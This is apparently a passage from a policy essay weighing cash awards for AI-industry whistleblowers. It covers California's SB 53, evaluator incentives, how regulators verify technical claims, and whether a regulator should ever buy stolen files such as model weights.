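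A regulator could reduce this temptation by refusing to pay anyone who takes model weights. It would rarely need the weights to prove a violation. A test report and the names of the people who saw it should usually be enough for investigators to demand the rest from the company. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that properly designed protections can avoid concerns about trade secrets. This is more plausible for a misleading risk report than for a security flaw, because a written description of the flaw may be all a hacker needs.

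The regulator would also have to protect what it received. SB 53 requires officials to restrict reports about companies' internal models to staff with a specific need to see them. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office take cybersecurity measures, mainly to protect informants' identities. The office would need to protect the technical contents of their reports just as strongly, since details of unfixed flaws at several developers would attract spies.

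Another objection is that awards could make staff stop writing down their concerns. An employee who fears that a model could help make a weapon might not put it in a message, in case a colleague uses the message to claim $1 million. Managers might ask staff to discuss bad results only in person. Losing written records would do more harm in AI safety than in tax, because engineers need them to fix what went wrong. The studies of whistleblower awards described earlier did not measure this effect.

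The best reply is to pay for evidence of concealment rather than evidence that somebody was worried. SB 53 exempts a developer's misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that recorded an employee's concern, investigated it and wrote down why it released the model anyway would therefore have a better defence than one with no records. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several leading developers have signed, also requires companies to document serious incidents and let staff challenge decisions about risk. Such rules would make missing records look suspicious, though some managers would still ask for a phone call instead of an email.

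### Paying people whose job is to find danger

Safety researchers and outside evaluators already earn money for finding problems, so an award would pay them twice for the same work. It could also give them a reason to hide a finding from the developer until they had reported it to the government. The National Law Review article criticized AB 2021 on similar grounds, arguing that even an employee directly responsible for privacy compliance could arguably have claimed an award while the company was trying to comply. Beri and Baker accept that auditors and others with strong existing incentives should perhaps not qualify on the same terms as everyone else.

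Excluding these people completely would be a mistake. They include the employees whom SB 53 specially protects, so exclusion would deny payment to the people California most expects to hear from. Also, although their job is to report problems to their employer, their salaries don't compensate them for risking their careers by reporting the employer to the state.

A waiting period would answer most of the objection. An evaluator could claim an award only after telling the developer and giving it a fixed time to respond, unless the danger was urgent or the developer was destroying evidence. The chip-smuggling bill has a similar 120-day rule for some compliance staff. That would be too long if a company planned to release a dangerous model the following week, so an AI programme would need a much shorter period for release decisions.

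Outside evaluators also risk their organisation losing every client in a small industry because of one report. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting "persons", a legal term that can include organisations, instead of "individuals". An award programme might do the same. Otherwise, an individual evaluator could collect the award while the organisation and its other staff bore much of the loss.

### Who decides whether a warning is right

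Experts can disagree about how dangerous a test result is. Suppose an internal test finds that a model helps novices plan an experiment with a dangerous virus. One biologist might find this alarming, while another might say that the novices could have found the same help in a textbook. Whether there is a case can depend on who is right, because SB 53 does not count a risk from information that is already public in a similar form.

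Ganz and Koch would protect anyone whose warning a reasonable person with similar expertise could have believed. Two engineers with opposite views can both pass this test, and neither should lose a job for reporting honestly. But the test is too weak for deciding awards, because a fund that paid $1 million for each reasonable but mistaken warning would soon run out of money.

Paying for facts that investigators can check would be safer. They can find out whether a test took place, what score the model got and whether the company told the state something different, all without having to predict a catastrophe. But an employee would get nothing for warning about a company that disclosed its results honestly and released the model anyway. A panel of experts could award a fixed payment in such a case, though some of its decisions would look foolish later.

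Even checking facts takes people who understand them. Beri and Baker cite estimates that the SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff, or between 500 and 830 tips per employee in 2024. An AI office would cover a much smaller industry, but anyone can now use a language model to write a convincing technical complaint. Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* compares paid tips to tax farming, in which governments let private collectors profit from gathering taxes, and predicts more abuse as people seeking awards start using AI.

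Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI reports to have technical experts or ready access to them. Hiring them would be expensive, since $10 million, enough for ten fixed payments, would pay about 18 engineers for a year at the median Anthropic salary quoted earlier. Even so, a new regulator would probably do better to spend the money on engineers first. They could act on unpaid reports as well as paid ones, and their competence would reassure insiders who doubt that anyone will act. Awards make more sense once the agency can recognise a good report.

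### Should a regulator ever buy stolen files?

German governments bought stolen bank records largely because Switzerland would not help them obtain the evidence by other means. An AI regulator will often deal with a developer in its own country. If legislators empower it to demand records and inspect systems, it has much less need to buy stolen files. The argument for buying is stronger when the developer is abroad and its government refuses to cooperate, but an intelligence service should handle those cases rather than a safety regulator.

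The market for stolen AI files would also be more dangerous than the one for bank discs. Rival companies and foreign governments might pay far more for a developer's secrets than a regulator could. A regulator that announced it bought stolen files could encourage a theft and then be outbid. Even if the regulator bought the files, the seller could keep a copy and sell it again.

The hardest case is an emergency. Suppose an anonymous seller demands $1 million before handing over test results showing that a model due for release next week could help someone start a pandemic. The regulator could order the developer to hand over its tests and delay the release, but a vague offer from a stranger may not justify such an order. Few officials would refuse to pay if they thought the offer was genuine, and it would be hard to blame them.

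A law could allow for this without inviting regular sales. It might let a judge approve a payment when lives are in immediate danger and officials have no other way to get the evidence in time, and require the regulator to tell the legislature afterwards. The German and European judges who accepted purchases of bank data did so partly because the purchases were rare. If officials used the emergency power every few months, they could no longer defend it on those grounds, and insiders would start to see it as a standing offer to buy evidence.

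In every other case, the regulator should pay only for lawful reports, which can still include documents. An engineer who sends the attorney general a test report that she was allowed to read at work has done something very different from a contractor who downloads everything on a server. The rules could accept documents that whistleblowers had permission to see and reasonably needed to prove a violation, and exclude model weights, working instructions for attacks and anything from a system they broke into. If the regulator publishes these limits, insiders can know before they copy a file whether doing so would disqualify them from the award.
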